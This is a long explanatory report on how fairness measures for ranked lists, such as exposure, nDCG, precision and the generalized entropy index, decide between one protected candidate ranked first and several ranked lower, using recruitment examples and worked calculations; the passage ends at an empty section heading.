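# One protected candidate at the top or many lower down: how fairness measures for ranked lists decide

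## Two ways to place a protected group in a ranked list

A recruiter searches a database of CVs for a software engineer, and the search returns a ranked list of six people who would all suit the job equally well. In one possible result, a woman is ranked first and five men follow her. In another, the first three are men and the last three are women. Which list is fairer to women?

The first list puts one woman in the place a recruiter is most likely to look at, while the second shows the recruiter three women, each ranked below three men. People who build or audit ranking systems usually decide which list is fairer with a fairness measure (many papers say "metric"), a formula that scores how fairly a ranked list treats groups. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) compares eleven of these formulas, which do not all score the same list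 as fairer in a pair like this one.

No two candidates in a ranking can share a place. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) point out in *Fairness in Ranking* that a classifier can pass or fail each applicant separately, while a ranking that moves one applicant up has to move another down. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) concludes that definitions of fairness written for classifiers fit hiring software badly, because the software returns an ordered shortlist.

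The protected group is the group whose treatment in the ranking is being checked, usually one with a history of disadvantage. The term comes from discrimination law, which covers characteristics such as sex, race, age, disability and religion. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) apply it well beyond these characteristics, and in one of their experiments the two groups are articles from two news sources. In the recruiter's case, women are the protected group and all other candidates form the second group.

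### Ranking everyone, or retrieving a few

The recruiter's two lists contain different numbers of women, which is possible only in some kinds of ranking. Schumacher and colleagues distinguish two settings. A full ranking includes the whole population, such as everyone who applied for a post. In retrieval, the system picks a small part of a much larger population and ranks only that part.

A full ranking includes every candidate, so the number of protected candidates is fixed in advance. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA*IR*, use the example of a conference with ten applicants, three of them from the protected group. All three appear in the ranking whatever order the organisers choose. The organisers may still have to decide whether places 1, 9 and 10 are better for the group than places 4, 5 and 6, but they never have to choose between including one protected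 applicant and including three.

When recruiters search a database, nothing fixes how many of the CVs they view belong to women. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. For each job, a recruiter viewed about 106 CVs on average, less than 0.06 per cent of the database, and contacted about 23 people. The recruiters could not easily have noticed a gender imbalance, because Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender in its search results.

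A full ranking effectively becomes a retrieved list when its reader stops at a cut-off. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) formally defines a top-k ranking as an ordering of k candidates from the pool that ignores everyone else. Zehlike and colleagues give an example in which four women and four men apply to a university and only the top four get an interview. Sorting by grades and test scores puts one woman in the top four, in third place. If the admissions officer wants the share of women in the top four to match their share of the pool, a second woman replaces the man in fourth place. If the officer also wants the shares to match as closely as possible at every shorter length, the first woman moves up from third place to second. A rule for short lists can therefore change how many women are on the list, as in the first step, or only their positions, as in the second.

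### Position weight, exposure and uniform relevance

To compare one high place with several low ones, a measure needs some value for each place. The position weight b(k) is the attention assumed for rank k. The common choice is

b(k) = 1 / log₂(k + 1),

which gives the first six places these weights:

| Place k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b(k) | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

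The weights fall quickly at first and then hardly at all. The weight drops by 0.37 from first place to second, but by only 0.03 from fifth to sixth.

Fair-ranking research took this formula from search engine evaluation, where it reflected the idea that users are less likely to view documents lower in the list. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, repeat an older complaint that nobody had justified the logarithm except by its smoothness. They then show that, given enough data, a search measure with logarithmic weights will consistently pick the better of two substantially different ranking functions. This property is useful for comparing search engines, but it isn't evidence about where recruiters look, and other position weights can change how the two lists compare. Changing the base of the logarithm doesn't affect the comparison, because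 it multiplies every weight by the same number.

Exposure is the sum of the position weights that a candidate or a group holds. Singh and Joachims treat it as the scarce resource that a ranking system allocates, because a job applicant's chance of an interview depends largely on it. For the women in the recruiter's two lists the sums are:

- one woman in first place: 1.00
- three women in places four to six: 0.43 + 0.39 + 0.36 = 1.17 (the rounded terms add up to 1.18; the unrounded sum is 1.174)

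The six places have a total weight of 3.30, so the women hold about 30 per cent of the exposure in the first list and 36 per cent in the second. By this measure, the second list treats women slightly better.

The result depends on taking a sum. Dividing each sum by the number of women in the list reverses the order, with 1.00 for the woman at the top and an average of 0.39 for the three lower down. Schumacher and colleagues instead divide by the size of the group in the whole population, which does not change the order because that size is the same for both lists.

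Singh and Joachims also give an example with six applicants for a software engineering post. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77 per cent of the employers making the search would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance puts the women in places four to six. Singh and Joachims report that the women get 30 per cent less exposure than the men, for an average difference in relevance of 0.03. With the weights above, average exposure is 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women. The gap is 0.32 in absolute terms and 45 per cent relative to the men, so the published figure understates the women's relative loss.

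Women who are in the database but not on the list also need an exposure value. The formula that Schumacher and colleagues use adds up weights only over the retrieved candidates, so everyone else has an exposure of zero. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra, 2023) describes another convention for search results, which treats missing relevant items as if they were at the very bottom of the whole collection. The two conventions give nearly the same result when weights fall quickly towards zero, but logarithmic weights fall so slowly that rank 180,000 would still carry a weight of 0.057. The list with one woman leaves out two whom the other list includes. Giving those two bottom places would raise the one-woman list's total from 1.00 to 1.11, which closes about two thirds of the gap between the lists. This report uses zero from here on, as is usual.

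The comparison also assumes uniform relevance, which means that all candidates are equally suitable. Schumacher and colleagues do not expect this to hold in practice, but they adopt it so that differences in merit cannot explain why one group ranks below the other. It also means that the recruiter is equally well served by either list. Discounted cumulative gain, the standard search measure that adds up relevance times position weight, is 3.30 for both lists when every candidate has a relevance of 1. Any reason to prefer one list must therefore come from a view about fairness.

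### The two lists at any length

The recruiter's lists are one example of a pair that exists for every even length 2N, where N is a whole number.

- The **one-at-top list** has a single protected candidate, who stands first.
- The **many-lower list** has N protected candidates, who fill the bottom half.

Schumacher and colleagues adapted the pair from work by Amigó and colleagues on document search, where relevant documents correspond to protected candidates. In the drawings below, ● is a protected candidate, ○ is anyone else, and first place is on the left.

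| N | One-at-top list | Exposure of ● | Many-lower list | Exposure of ● |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ● ○ | 1.00 | ○ ● | 0.63 |
| 2 | ● ○ ○ ○ | 1.00 | ○ ○ ● ● | 0.93 |
| 3 | ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ | 1.00 | ○ ○ ○ ● ● ● | 1.17 |

Both lists are deliberately extreme. One has a single protected candidate in the best place and the other has N protected candidates in the N worst places, so comparing them weighs quality of placement against quantity. Exposure is higher for the one-at-top list when the lists have two or four places, and for the many-lower list when they have six. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that such a switch may be reasonable, and they express it as two conditions, a closeness threshold for short lists and a deepness threshold for long ones.

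With N = 1, each list has one protected candidate, and standing first is better than standing second. From N = 2 on, which list is ahead in protected candidates depends on how far down you count. With N = 3, a recruiter who stops after three names has seen one woman in the one-at-top list and none in the many-lower list. After four names the count is one in each, and after six it is one against three. For any such N, the one-at-top list is ahead through the first N places, the two are level at place N + 1, and the many-lower list is ahead from place N + 2 on.

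A score reduces each list to a single number, so it must rank one list above the other or judge them equal. Each list is ahead over part of its length, so there is no uncontroversial way to choose between these outcomes. Ferrante, Ferro and Maistro (2015) show in *Towards a Formal Framework for Utility-oriented Measurements of Retrieval Effectiveness* that two valid search measures can order such a pair in opposite ways.

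The conditions for a "valid" score are weak here. The score must not fall when a more relevant item replaces a less relevant one in the same place, or when a more relevant item trades places with a less relevant one above it. If "relevant" is taken to mean "protected", two very simple scores meet these conditions. The first is the number of protected candidates, which at N = 3 is 1 for the one-at-top list and 3 for the many-lower list. The second is 1 divided by the rank of the highest protected candidate, which is 1 for the one-at-top list and 0.25 for the many-lower list.

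Ferrante and colleagues also have a way to find out how strongly a given score leans. Put one relevant item at the top of a list and nothing relevant below it. Then take a second list of the same length, with nothing relevant at the top, and fill it with relevant items from the bottom upwards until its score is at least as high. The place where the filling stops is the balancing index. (Their version allows the top item to be more relevant than the others, a difference that uniform relevance removes.)

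For exposure with logarithmic weights and six places, the index is 4, because the two women at the bottom have a combined exposure of 0.74 and a third brings the total past the 1.00 of first place. With twenty places, five protected candidates at the very bottom outweigh one at the top, and with a hundred places, seven do. If it seems odd that places 94 to 100 together count for more than first place, the objection is to the logarithm, which gives the hundredth place 15 per cent of the attention of the first.

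Expected reciprocal rank is at the other end. It is a search measure based on a user who may stop looking after finding something relevant. Ferrante and colleagues found that its balancing index is 1 for lists of every length. This means that relevant items in all the remaining places cannot make up for an irrelevant item in first place.

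## Stating which list should win at which length

Researchers have published two sets of conditions that specify which of these two lists should win at each length, one for search engines and one for fairness. Both sets call the condition on short lists a closeness threshold and the condition on long lists a deepness threshold, but they require opposite winners. A measure that "has a deepness threshold" could therefore favor either list when the lists are long, depending on which set is meant.

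### The version for document search

Amigó, Spina and Carrillo-de-Albornoz (2018), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Diversity Evaluation Metrics*, set out ten conditions for measures of search results. Five of them, including both thresholds, come from work that Amigó published with other co-authors in 2013. A document here is either relevant to the query or not, and the thresholds are:

- **Closeness threshold (search).** For some small number m, a list with m irrelevant documents followed by m relevant ones scores higher than a list with one relevant document in first place.
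- **Deepness threshold (search).** For some large number n, the list with one relevant document in first place scores higher than a list with n irrelevant documents followed by n relevant ones.

Replacing "relevant" with "protected" turns these lists into the many-lower and one-at-top lists. The many-lower list must win at some short length, and the one-at-top list must win when the lists are long.

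Amigó and colleagues assume that people searching read from the top until they have found enough or lost patience. Looking at the first few results takes so little effort that people look at all of them, so two good results in third and fourth place are worth more than one in first. Hardly anyone gets as far as place 1,001, so a thousand good results that start there are worth less than one at the top.

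This reasoning only works if a second relevant result is worth having. Amigó and colleagues assume it is, because in their conditions no single document fully satisfies the searcher. Someone who just wants the address of a company's website doesn't need a second result. For such searches, Amigó and colleagues suggest reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result and ignores everything below it.

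They also allow an exception to the closeness threshold for audio-only search, where results may arrive one at a time. A listener has to sit through two useless results before hearing the two good ones, while someone at a screen can skip the useless ones at a glance.

### The version for fairness

Schumacher and colleagues state their two conditions for retrieval. Both conditions assume uniform relevance and compare lists of equal length 2N.

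- **Closeness threshold (fairness).** For every population there is a whole number N′ such that, for all N ≤ N′, the one-at-top list scores higher than the many-lower list.
- **Deepness threshold (fairness).** For every population there is a whole number N′ such that, for all N ≥ N′, the many-lower list scores higher than the one-at-top list.

N′ can differ between the two conditions and from one population to another. Side by side, the two versions require these winners:

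| | Short lists | Long lists |
|---|---|---|
| Search (Amigó and colleagues) | many-lower | one-at-top |
| Fairness (Schumacher and colleagues) | one-at-top | many-lower |

Schumacher and colleagues adapted their conditions from the search ones, but their explanations, definitions and proofs all contain the reversal, so it is not a misprint in one formula. They justify it briefly by saying one might argue that a single protected candidate at the top is better in a small set, while the number of protected candidates should count for more in a longer list. This is a view about fairness that doesn't depend on how far anyone reads.

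Because of this reversal, the same calculation can pass in one paper and fail in the other. If protected candidates replace relevant documents, discounted cumulative gain with logarithmic weights equals the protected group's exposure. When the lists are long, this sum is higher for the many-lower list, so Amigó and colleagues mark the normalised measure, nDCG, as failing the deepness threshold. Schumacher and colleagues prove that exposure difference, which subtracts one group's exposure from the other's, passes it. Their proof reduces to the same sum of logarithmic weights.

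Citing a property by number is no safer than citing it by name, because the numbering changed between versions. *Evaluating Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Lutz, Schumacher and colleagues, 2022), an early conference version of the work, had thirteen properties and ten measures. Its slides list deepness as property 11 and closeness as property 12, without defining them. The preprint, dated 2 January 2023, has eleven measures, swaps those two numbers and renames property 13 from "confidence" to "sensitivity". The journal version appeared in *ACM Transactions on Social Computing* in 2025. The definitions above come from the preprint, so anyone citing the journal article should check its wording and numbering first. For either version, writing out which list has to win is safer than citing a threshold by name or number.

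### What a list of two can prove

At N = 1, each list has one protected candidate (● ○ and ○ ●), so the one-at-top list wins under any measure that rates a list better when its protected candidate comes first.

A win at N = 1 is enough to pass the fairness version of closeness, because the definition requires a win at every N up to N′, and N′ can be 1. In their proof for the exposure measures, Schumacher and colleagues set N′ = 1 and check that the weight of first place, 1, is larger than the weight of second place, 0.63. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the measures distinguish first place from second.

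Failing a fairness condition is more informative about a measure than passing one. In the experiments of Schumacher and colleagues, all the measures that compare exposure between groups pass both conditions, while those that compare the list with a target share fail closeness at N = 1. A measure that doesn't reward putting the protected candidate first out of two measures something other than disadvantage to that group.

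The search version has the same weakness in the other condition, deepness. Taken literally, its formula requires only that the one-at-top list wins at some n, and n = 1 is enough. Nearly every measure that depends on order would then pass. Amigó and colleagues mark several such measures as failing, so they must mean that the one-at-top list wins at every length beyond some point. The rest of this section uses that reading of their deepness threshold.

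The fairness version of deepness leaves a different gap because it sets no limit on how long the lists must be before the many-lower list wins. A measure that began to favour that list only at 5,000 places would pass, but it wouldn't help someone whose lists have twenty.

Asking for the crossover length, where the measure switches from favoring one list to favoring the other, closes both gaps. Exposure with logarithmic weights switches at a length of six and never switches back, which is much more useful to know than that the measure passed two tests.

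### Where the search measures change sides

Amigó and colleagues report which common search measures meet their two thresholds. Calculating both lists' scores at each length also shows where the higher-scoring list changes, and reveals some errors in the published results.

Reciprocal rank, expected reciprocal rank and nDCG have already come up. The other three are:

- **Precision at k (P@k)** is the share of the first k results that are relevant.
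- **Average precision** takes the share of relevant documents down to each relevant document's place, adds up these shares, and divides by the number of relevant documents in the collection. With N = 3, the many-lower list gets 1/4 + 2/5 + 3/6 = 1.15 before the division and the one-at-top list gets 1.
- **Rank-biased precision** uses a reader who moves on from each result to the next with probability p. Place k then has a weight of p^(k−1), apart from a constant that doesn't affect the comparison.

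| Measure | Lengths at which one-at-top wins | Lengths at which many-lower wins | Closeness (search), as published | Deepness (search), as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 2 and 4 | 6 and up | met | not met |
| nDCG, no cut-off | 2 and 4 | 6 and up | not listed | not listed |
| nDCG@10 | 2, 4, then 14 and up | 6 to 12 | met | not met |
| P@10 | 20 and up | 4 to 16 | met | met |
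| Reciprocal rank | all | none | not met | met |
| Expected reciprocal rank | all | none | not met | met |
| Rank-biased precision, p = 0.8 | 2, then 12 and up | 4 to 10 | met | met |

(P@10 gives equal scores at lengths 2 and 18. The published results are for nDCG@k and P@k with no particular k.)

The paper contradicts itself on P@k. Its results table marks P@k as meeting both thresholds, as shown above, but its text groups P@k with reciprocal rank and expected reciprocal rank as measures that fail closeness. The table is right for P@10. A list with one relevant document at the top and none below it scores 1/10, while a list with two irrelevant documents followed by two relevant ones scores 2/10. The many-lower list scores higher, so P@10 meets the closeness threshold. The text is right only for cut-offs of three or less, which exclude the relevant document in fourth place.

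The published result for nDCG@k, "not met", also looks wrong, at least for a fixed cut-off. When the cut-off is 10 and the list has twenty places, all ten relevant documents in the many-lower list are in places 11 to 20 and add nothing to its score. The one-at-top list therefore wins at that length and every greater one, as the deepness threshold requires. "Not met" is correct for nDCG without a cut-off. Adding a cut-off can therefore reverse which list scores higher when the lists are long, even though the weights above the cut-off stay the same.

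For rank-biased precision the result depends on p. The weights in the bottom half of the list add up to

pᴺ(1 − pᴺ) / (1 − p),

and the many-lower list wins when this is more than 1. The top of the fraction is a number multiplied by 1 minus itself, so it can't be more than 1/4. If p is 0.75 or less, the whole expression never gets above 1 and the many-lower list never wins, so the measure fails closeness. Amigó and colleagues used values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 in their experiments. At these values the many-lower list wins from four places up to 10, 40 and 914 places respectively, after which the one-at-top list wins again.

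The winning list changes twice as length increases under rank-biased precision, as it does under nDCG@10, so a single crossover length is not enough to describe either measure. For measures like these, it is better to state the winner at every length used.

How much the thresholds matter for ordinary search results is less clear. Amigó and colleagues tested measures on thirty sets of results submitted to a 2014 search competition, with fifty topics. They scored each measure on how well it detected improvements that all the other measures agreed on. Rank-biased precision, which they mark as meeting both thresholds, scored 0.791. Average precision scored 0.793 and discounted cumulative gain with a cut-off of 1,000 scored 0.796, although they mark both as failing deepness. Reciprocal rank did clearly worse, at 0.649. Meeting both thresholds therefore brought no visible advantage on this test.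 But the test rewards agreement with other measures, and agreement among search measures is weak evidence of which of two extreme lists is fairer.

### What kind of reader would justify each version

If the position weight b(k) is the probability that a reader looks at place k, the sum of the weights is the average number of places the reader looks at. Each version of the thresholds implies a particular shape for the weights.

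The search version fits a reader who looks at everything near the top and almost nothing further down. P@10 is the extreme case, where the reader stops after ten results. The version's deepness threshold also holds for a much wider range of readers. If the average number of places read stays below some limit however long the list gets, the weights far down must become tiny. In a long enough list, the weights in the bottom half then add up to less than the weight of first place, so the list with one protected candidate at the top wins.

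The fairness version needs almost the reverse, with attention that drops steeply at the top and then has a long, flat tail. For the one-at-top list to win at four places, first place has to receive more attention than third and fourth together. For the many-lower list to win in all long lists, the number of names the reader looks at has to grow without limit as the list gets longer. Logarithmic weights have this shape. Taken as probabilities, they describe a reader who looks at an average of about 21 names in a list of 100 and about 123 in a list of 1,000.

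The one-at-top list can win at every length even when the average number of places read grows without limit. With weights of 1/k, that average grows very slowly, from about 5 in a list of 100 to about 7 in a list of 1,000. The weights in the bottom half of the list never add up to more than 0.69, which is less than the top place's weight of 1, so the one-at-top list always wins. This measure passes the fairness version of closeness but fails the fairness version of deepness.

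Some recruiters might read in the way that the fairness version needs, if the length of the list reflects how many people they want. A recruiter with four names and one vacancy may ring the first and stop, while a recruiter building a pool of temporary staff may work through all 200 names. The audio exception supports the same winner in short lists, because a reader who receives names one at a time may well stop after the first. But an average of 106 CVs are viewed per job at Jobindex, and a recruiter who read only the top 106 names in a list of 400 would see none of the protected candidates in the many-lower list, who start at place 201.

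The many-lower list could also deserve to win in long lists for a reason unrelated to reading. If everyone on the list is automatically invited to take a test, a candidate in place 390 gets the same invitation as the one in first place. Only the number of protected candidates on the list matters then, so position weights are irrelevant. But the many-lower list should then also win in a list of four.

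The two versions conflict less in short lists than the table of required winners suggests. A measure can meet both closeness thresholds by preferring the one-at-top list at two places and the many-lower list at four. No measure can meet both deepness thresholds, because the versions require opposite winners in long enough lists. The choice between them therefore matters mainly for long lists, and it depends on whether people far down the list benefit from being there.

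### Writing a requirement that someone can check

A usable requirement specifies actual lengths. For a recruitment site that shows shortlists of up to ten people and search pages of twenty to fifty, it might read, "With equally suitable candidates, the one-at-top list must score higher at every even length from 2 to 10, and the many-lower list at every even length from 20 to 50." This leaves lengths from 12 to 18 open, which is reasonable if the site never shows lists of that size. The requirement should also specify whether a tie counts as a failure, because P@10, for example, gives the two lists the same score at length 2.

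Exposure with logarithmic weights passes both fairness thresholds but fails this requirement, because the many-lower list already wins by six places. Weights of 1/k^0.8, which fall faster, would meet the requirement, since the one-at-top list wins up to ten places and the many-lower list wins from twelve on. The crossover can therefore move a long way without changing the general form of the measure.

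Weights adjusted until the preferred list wins no longer describe readers' attention, which is what they are supposed to do. It is better to write down the required winners and the assumed reading behaviour separately, then check whether they agree. If weights fitted to real readers put the crossover at six places and the requirement puts it above ten, one of the two is wrong, or the requirement rests on some benefit other than being seen. The people responsible should settle which of these is true before they choose a measure.

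## Arguments for one candidate at the top and for many lower down

Arguments for placing one protected candidate at the top concern how much a position is worth to the person in it. Arguments for placing many lower down concern how many people benefit. They also raise the question of how exposure is divided among the group's members, which measuring the group's exposure as a whole doesn't show.

### What speaks for the top place

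Readers spread their attention very unevenly. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) cites research in which the top search results received most of the clicks, often regardless of their relevance. It also mentions services such as Uber, which by default show a customer only the best match. On a service like that, three women in places four to six would get no attention.

A less extreme model in the same paper gives each place half the attention of the place above it, and none to places below the fifth. Biega and colleagues say that these weights closely follow what earlier studies of readers observed. First place has a weight of 0.50 and places four to six have a total of 0.09, so the woman at the top gets more than five times the attention of the three women lower down combined.

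A system can also be unfair to a group that has the right number of places if it always ranks that group last. Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2022), in *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings*, reject such a system because the group would have little visibility. They give the example of several companies with similar vacancies that use the same recruitment system. If biased scores push the protected group down, every company sees the same list with the same people near the bottom, so equal numbers on the list may not bring equal opportunities.

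The case for the top place is weaker when the first candidate often falls through. Suppose a recruiter with one vacancy and six names rings the candidates in order until one accepts, and each accepts with probability a. With the one-at-top list, a woman gets the job with probability a. With the many-lower list, all three men have to decline and at least one woman has to accept, which has probability

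(1 − a)³ × [1 − (1 − a)³].

If half of all candidates accept, a woman gets the job 50 per cent of the time with the one-at-top list and 11 per cent with the many-lower list. If only one in ten accepts, the figures are 10 and 20 per cent. The two lists do equally well when about 24.5 per cent accept. So even with a single vacancy, which list gives a woman the better chance depends on how often the recruiter has to go further down.

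### What speaks for numbers

The two women whom the one-at-top list leaves out are as suitable as the men who appear instead, and another woman's first place does not help them. This argument is based on the idea that fairness is owed to each person. It is much weaker if nobody reads as far as fourth place, because the three women in the many-lower list then have no real chance. It is also somewhat weaker if one woman's success helps the others, for example by making an employer more willing to consider the next woman who applies.

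Another argument for many lower down is that a group should not depend on one person's success, but having more candidates does not always make it more likely that at least one is hired. Suppose there are several vacancies. On one list, a woman in first place has a 30 per cent chance of getting a job. On another, three women lower down each have an independent 10 per cent chance. Either list leads to an average of 0.3 women hired. The chance that no woman is hired is 70 per cent with the first list and 73 per cent with the second. The second list also gives a chance of about 3 per cent that two or three women are hired.

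The argument is stronger if the same woman heads the list for many employers. Once she accepts a job or withdraws, all those lists lose their only woman.

Finally, a single prominent member of a group can hide the exclusion of the rest. A platform can point to the woman in first place as evidence that it treats women well, even if no other woman ever gets onto a list. Group exposure doesn't reveal this, because it adds together the exposure of everyone in the group. Over ten searches that each return a one-at-top list, the women's total exposure is 10.00 whether the same woman comes first every time or ten different women come first once each.

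### Measuring inequality inside the group

A measure can distinguish these cases only if it uses each person's exposure. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) take a suitable family of formulas, the generalized entropy index, from the economics of income inequality. They wrote about classifiers and left rankings for later work, but the formulas need only a non-negative benefit for each person, and exposure can serve as that benefit.

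The family has a parameter, usually written α. With α = 2, the index for n people with exposures x₁ to xₙ and average exposure μ is

G = (1 / 2n) × Σ [(xᵢ / μ)² − 1].

This is half the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average). It is 0 when everyone has the same exposure and reaches its maximum of (n − 1)/2 when one person has all the exposure.

Suppose there are ten women in the population and the list has six places. As before, women not on the list have an exposure of 0.

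- **One-at-top list.** The exposures are 1.00 and nine zeros, so the average is 0.10. The woman at the top has ten times the average, and the square of that is 100. The index is (100 − 10) / 20 = 4.5.
- **Many-lower list.** The exposures are 0.43, 0.39, 0.36 and seven zeros, so the average is 0.117. The three women on the list have 3.67, 3.30 and 3.03 times the average, and the squares add up to 33.54. The index is (33.54 − 10) / 20 = 1.18.

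Exposure is much more unequal among the women in the first case. Its value of 4.5 is the highest possible for ten people, so no other inequality index that falls when exposure moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one could rank the second case as more unequal.

However, the index does not measure the group's total exposure. A list with one woman in last place also scores 4.5. Three women in the top three places get more exposure than three in the bottom three, but they score slightly worse (1.31 compared with 1.18) because the weights differ more near the top. The index mostly reflects how many women are on the list, since three women with equal exposure would score 1.17.

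The values also depend on the size of the group. With a hundred women in the population instead of ten, the two lists score 49.5 and 16.3, so comparisons are only meaningful within one population.

### Splitting unfairness into two parts

Unlike the better-known Gini coefficient, the index can be split into a between-group part and a within-group part that add up exactly to its value for the whole population. The between-group part is the index calculated after replacing everyone's exposure with their group's average. The within-group part is the sum of the groups' own indices, each weighted by the group's share of the population and by the square of the ratio of its average exposure to the overall average.

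Adding ten men to the ten women gives these results for the six-place lists:

| | One-at-top | Many-lower |
|---|---|---|
| Index among women | 4.50 | 1.18 |
| Index among men | 0.54 | 1.31 |
| Within-group part | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Between-group part | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Whole population | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The total is the same because both lists give the same six weights to six of the twenty people, and only the people who receive them differ. In a single list of fixed length, reducing the between-group part therefore increases the within-group part by the same amount.

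The within-group part is slightly higher for the many-lower list, even though exposure among the women is far more equal, because three men now hold the three best places and the other seven get no exposure. Anyone checking whether one woman's high place hides the exclusion of the other women should use the women's own index, not the combined within-group figure.

Speicher and colleagues prove a related result for classifiers, where total unfairness can change. If the classifier with the lowest total unfairness does not also have the lowest between-group part, then minimising the between-group part alone increases both the within-group part and the total. In their experiments on predicting income and reoffending, some methods that removed differences between groups had this effect.

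*Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) compared group fairness with individual fairness for the people who receive recommendations. For one language model that recommended films, the Gini coefficient of recommendation quality was 0.130 between twelve groups defined by gender, age and occupation, but 0.705 between individual users. Some gap is expected because averages usually vary less than the individual values behind them, but the size of this one shows how much inequality between individuals a group score can miss.

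Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, applied the generalized entropy index to exposure itself. They tested eight methods for making recommendations fairer to providers, which in their study were game publishers, product brands and breweries. Two of their findings are relevant to the choice between the lists.

Methods with similar total inequality could differ in how much of it lay within groups and how much between them. On Amazon's video games data, two methods that reorder finished lists scored 0.35 and 0.30 with α = 0. Most of the remaining inequality was within groups under the first method, but it was split more evenly under the second. The split also depended on how Li and colleagues drew the groups. Most of the inequality was usually within groups when they grouped providers by catalogue size, but the between-group part was often much larger,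 especially for the game publishers, when they grouped providers by how often users chose their items.

Second, the fairest method could change with α. Low values give more weight to providers with very little exposure, and high values to those with a lot. In one of the brewery tests, one method was fairest at α = 0 and 0.5, and another at 1 and 2. At α = 0 the index is undefined if any provider has zero exposure, so Li and colleagues added a tiny constant to every provider's exposure. In a test where 23 game publishers had no exposure, changing that constant moved the score from 15.4 to 7.9. Most of the women in the six-place example also have no exposure, which is a good reason to use α = 2 there.

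These groups are commercial, and Li and colleagues merged the smallest providers into one, which may hide inequality among them. Their results show that the split can reveal something a total hides, but they do not show how exposure is divided among women or ethnic minorities on a recruitment site.

### Taking turns over many lists

Choosing between one woman at the top and three lower down is hard partly because the choice concerns a single list. A recruitment site produces thousands of lists, and different people can come first in different lists.

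Biega and colleagues define amortized fairness over a series of rankings. They add up each person's attention and relevance across the series and require the ratio of the two sums to be the same for everyone. Someone who gets too little attention for their relevance in one ranking can move up in a later one. If the ratio is the same for every individual, it is also the same for every group.

With ten women and ten men who are all equally suitable, a rota achieves this. After each search, the person at the top goes to the back and everyone else moves up one place. After twenty searches, everyone has held each of the six places once and has a total exposure of 3.30. The index is then 0 for the women, for the men and for the whole population.

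Rotating only the women achieves less. If each of ten one-at-top lists puts a different woman first, every woman ends up with an exposure of 1.00, so inequality among the women disappears. The same happens if the women take turns in places four to six across ten many-lower lists, and each ends up with 1.17. This answers the objection that one woman gets all the women's exposure, but the group still gets only 1.00 or 1.17 per list, when half the exposure would be 1.65. To close that gap, the site also has to vary which group comes first. Alternating between lists with three women last and lists with three women first would give the group an average of exactly 1.65 per list.

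Taking turns can be slow, because when only first place gets attention, a full cycle takes as many rankings as there are people. Biega and colleagues saw this in their simulations with Airbnb listings, including 3,944 in Boston. They also found that people who appear in few rankings need a longer period before their attention evens out. Moving a less relevant candidate up also makes the list worse for the reader, so they limited how much quality each ranking may lose.

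Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, pursue the same goal by drawing a ranking at random each time someone submits a query. They measure each item's expected exposure, which is its average exposure over the possible draws. Items equally relevant to the query should have equal expected exposure. A fixed ranking always breaks this rule, because one of two equally relevant items must come first.

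They apply the rule to each query separately, whereas Biega and colleagues add up attention across queries. A site could then make up for a programmer's low place in searches for programmers by showing her high up in searches for accountants, which would help neither her nor the employer.

Expected exposure is now in regular use. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes a competition in which systems had to return several rankings for each query, so that the organisers could average the exposure of each group of authors across them. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, train ranking systems directly on expected exposure. But Diaz and colleagues' group version again adds up the exposure of everyone in the group, so a system could meet its target by always giving that exposure to the same few women.

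### When there is only one list

An employer with one vacancy and one shortlist has no later list in which to make up for any unfairness in this one. The employer can draw the order at random, which gives all candidates the same chance beforehand, but the recruiter will see only the order drawn. *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* (2024) notes that a single ranking cannot exactly satisfy most definitions of fairness, and that researchers therefore commonly apply them to the average over many rankings.

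Average exposure can be equal between two groups even when every individual list favours one of them. A system that chooses with equal probability between ranking three women first and ranking them last gives both groups an expected exposure of 1.65. Over a thousand searches, the two kinds of list will roughly balance, but a recruiter filling one vacancy has an even chance of getting the list with all three women at the bottom.

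Gorantla and colleagues therefore want a guarantee for each list the system actually draws. Their method keeps the number of places for each group within set limits, a kind of minimum-representation rule, and then chooses at random among the possible arrangements of the groups. If the limits require exactly three women in six places, there are twenty arrangements, ten of which have a woman first. The guarantee rules out the one-at-top list, but the many-lower list is one of the twenty and so has a 5 per cent chance of being drawn.

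Whether candidates can take turns at the top depends on who controls the lists. In the example of several companies with similar vacancies, each company sees only one shortlist, but the firm that runs the shared system could give each company a different order. This helps only if the candidates are still looking for work and the vacancies are comparable, since first place for a one-day job does not make up for last place for a permanent one.

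Even with a single shortlist, an employer who knows of three suitable women can avoid both extreme lists. Putting women in first, fourth and sixth place gives them 1.79 of the 3.30 available, or 54 per cent, and includes as many women as the many-lower list. The choice between the extremes is unavoidable for someone who has to judge existing lists or pick the measure used to judge them.

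## Finding out how the list is read and who is chosen from it

How far people read varies widely, from about 106 CVs per job at Jobindex to the single match that some services show. Position weights should therefore reflect how the list's own users read it. Researchers can study this by tracking users' eyes, correcting click records for position, or randomizing the order.

### Eyes, clicks and shuffled lists

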